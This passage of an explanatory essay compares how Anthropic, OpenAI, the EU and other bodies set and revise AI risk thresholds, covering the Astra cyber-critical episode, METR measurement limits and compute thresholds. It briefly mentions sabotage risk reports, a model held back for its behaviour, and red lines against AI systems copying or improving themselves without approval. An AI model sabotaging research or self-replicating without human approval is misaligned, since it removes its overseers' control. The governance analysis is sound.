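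Declaring the threshold met on the basis of a forecast was stricter than waiting for proof, but the resulting measures are less strict than the pause Anthropic promised in 2023. Under the policy, the company plans to record critical development work, improve security and test models' alignment more systematically. It said it was still evaluating the implications. It had already met one related goal in October, almost three months early, when it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

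In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, and wants legislation to slow it instead. He says, however, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated models' risk from low to critical in four areas. The company could release a model only if its risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI kept only the top two levels and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

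Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while a Critical capability could create new routes to such harm. Models with High capability need safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability also need them during development. The definitions for cybersecurity are more specific.

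| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Add sufficient safeguards before release |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, then apply them during development too |

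OpenAI first treated a model as High capability in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, and in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. Both times it did so as a precaution, without proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both Astra and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

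On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical, and the company began releasing it two days later. At first, only a group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI acted before it was certain and accepted real drawbacks. But it was still deciding which safeguards would be adequate while it prepared a model that needed them. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Independent judgment would have been especially valuable then. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) says the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July,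 though the company says the team remains.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, which the High and Critical capability levels do not measure. A company that looks only at capability thresholds could miss this kind of problem.

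### Learning or a shifting baseline

Side by side, the main episodes look like this.

| Threshold | Did a model cross it? | What the company did | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons, May 2025 | It could not rule this out | Added the required protections | Narrowed the security standard eight days earlier |
| OpenAI, High in biology (2025) and cybersecurity (2026) | It could not rule this out | Added safeguards as a precaution | Had rewritten the framework in April 2025 |
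| Anthropic, AI research, February 2026 | It said no, with limited confidence | Published a sabotage report anyway | Replaced the policy two weeks later |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity, August–September 2026 | Yes | Paused some work, then restricted the release | Began rewriting the framework during the episode |
| Anthropic, AI research, November 2026 | Yes, based on expected progress | Began evaluating the implications | Had already dropped the pause and changed the baseline |

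The companies can reasonably say they changed their thresholds because they learned more. They wrote the first ones before anyone had much experience testing for these dangers, and some requirements turned out to be impossible to check. Several revisions to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also added scrutiny. Version 2.1 introduced a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs, and version 3.2 let the trust that oversees the company request outside reviews of its Risk Reports.

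If revisions only corrected mistakes in early guesses, some should have made a pause more likely, because those mistakes should go in both directions. Anthropic's revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy have mostly strengthened reporting and review while weakening its obligation to stop. Version 3.0 also came suspiciously soon after Anthropic's statement about Claude Opus 4.6, but a complete rewrite takes months, so Anthropic had probably started work on it well before the statement.

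NASA came to accept damaged O-rings after earlier flights had returned safely, whereas Anthropic cited competition and a lack of regulation when it weakened its promise. Anthropic did not claim that AI had turned out to be less dangerous, so its staff may have been as worried as ever.

### When nobody can measure the threshold

In 2026 METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Suppose the longest tasks in a test are five that each take an expert 16 hours, and a model completes all five. On the illustrative success curve used earlier, a model with a 20-hour horizon would do this only about 5% of the time, so the tested model's horizon is probably longer than that. But the result barely distinguishes a 160-hour horizon from a 1,600-hour one, because models with those horizons would complete all five tasks 62% and 95% of the time, respectively.

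If a regulator had set a threshold at 40 hours, models would pass it about five months after they passed 16, assuming a doubling every four months, but the test could not show when they did. METR added much longer tasks in November, but at that rate even a test with a limit ten times as high would be useful for only about 13 more months.

Models also outgrew Anthropic's best tests of research ability. The company then relied more on the overall trend, but a faster trend appears in the scores only after researchers have done the work behind it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

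Outsiders have even less evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup could help others go faster.

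When measurement is poor, a company can treat a threshold as crossed until it can show otherwise, so that a saturated test leads to more caution. Both companies did this for biology, and OpenAI also did it for cybersecurity.

### Thresholds set by law

The European Union's AI Act avoids testing by counting the computing used to train a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For a standard language model,

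training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. The developer can calculate this figure before training starts, and a model's poor performance on a test does not lower it.

The developer cannot change the threshold either. The European Commission can, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission can also apply the rules to models below the threshold, and a company can argue that its model above the threshold is not dangerous enough to count. Crossing the threshold requires the developer to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure, but does not by itself require anyone to stop work on the model.

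A computing threshold can become too loose as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would need about 10²⁴ in 2026, and the presumption would no longer apply to it. Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the training total.

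How easily a government can change a threshold depends on the threshold's legal form. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it lasted less than fifteen months because his successor could revoke it on his own authority. Legislation is harder to change, but it can still be revised. In November 2025, months before the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses were due to apply, the European Commission proposed delaying them.

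California lets companies choose their own thresholds but makes changes more visible. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. Williams and Freund note that the laws in California, New York and the EU built on voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's.

Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, includes a criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its RSP, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. A law can prevent this only if it sets minimum standards itself.

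### International red lines

A red line is a limit that no developer may cross, whatever its competitors do. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists proposed several red lines, one of which was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to define intolerable risks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with that promise. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but no such agreement appears to exist.

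Red lines about behavior hold up better over time than thresholds based on test scores, because a ban on AI copying itself without permission means the same thing however capable the model is. But people can interpret the words loosely. If AI agents run thousands of experiments a day and a manager approves a summary each evening, the company could say that humans approve every improvement, even if nobody understands the work. Amodei's proposed speed limits on self-improvement would avoid some of this vagueness, but legislators would have to choose a baseline for normal speed, and Anthropic's experience shows that this choice matters a lot.

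A treaty also needs a way to update its limits. If members of the Montreal Protocol cannot reach consensus, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten controls on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without further ratification. An AI treaty could make limits similarly easy to tighten but require unanimity to loosen them.

### Which designs have been hardest to move

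The EU's computing threshold has been the hardest to change so far. Developers can calculate whether a model crosses it but cannot revise it, and it has stayed the same since legislators adopted it in 2024. But it is still new, and developers who cross it have to do much less than pause.

The companies' promises to add safeguards have held up better than their promises to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI both added protections when they could not rule out a dangerous capability, because doing so still let them release the model. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unconditionally before it had to act on it. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra but began releasing the model within a month. Nobody has yet tested a threshold that an outside body controls and that requires a leading developer to stop.
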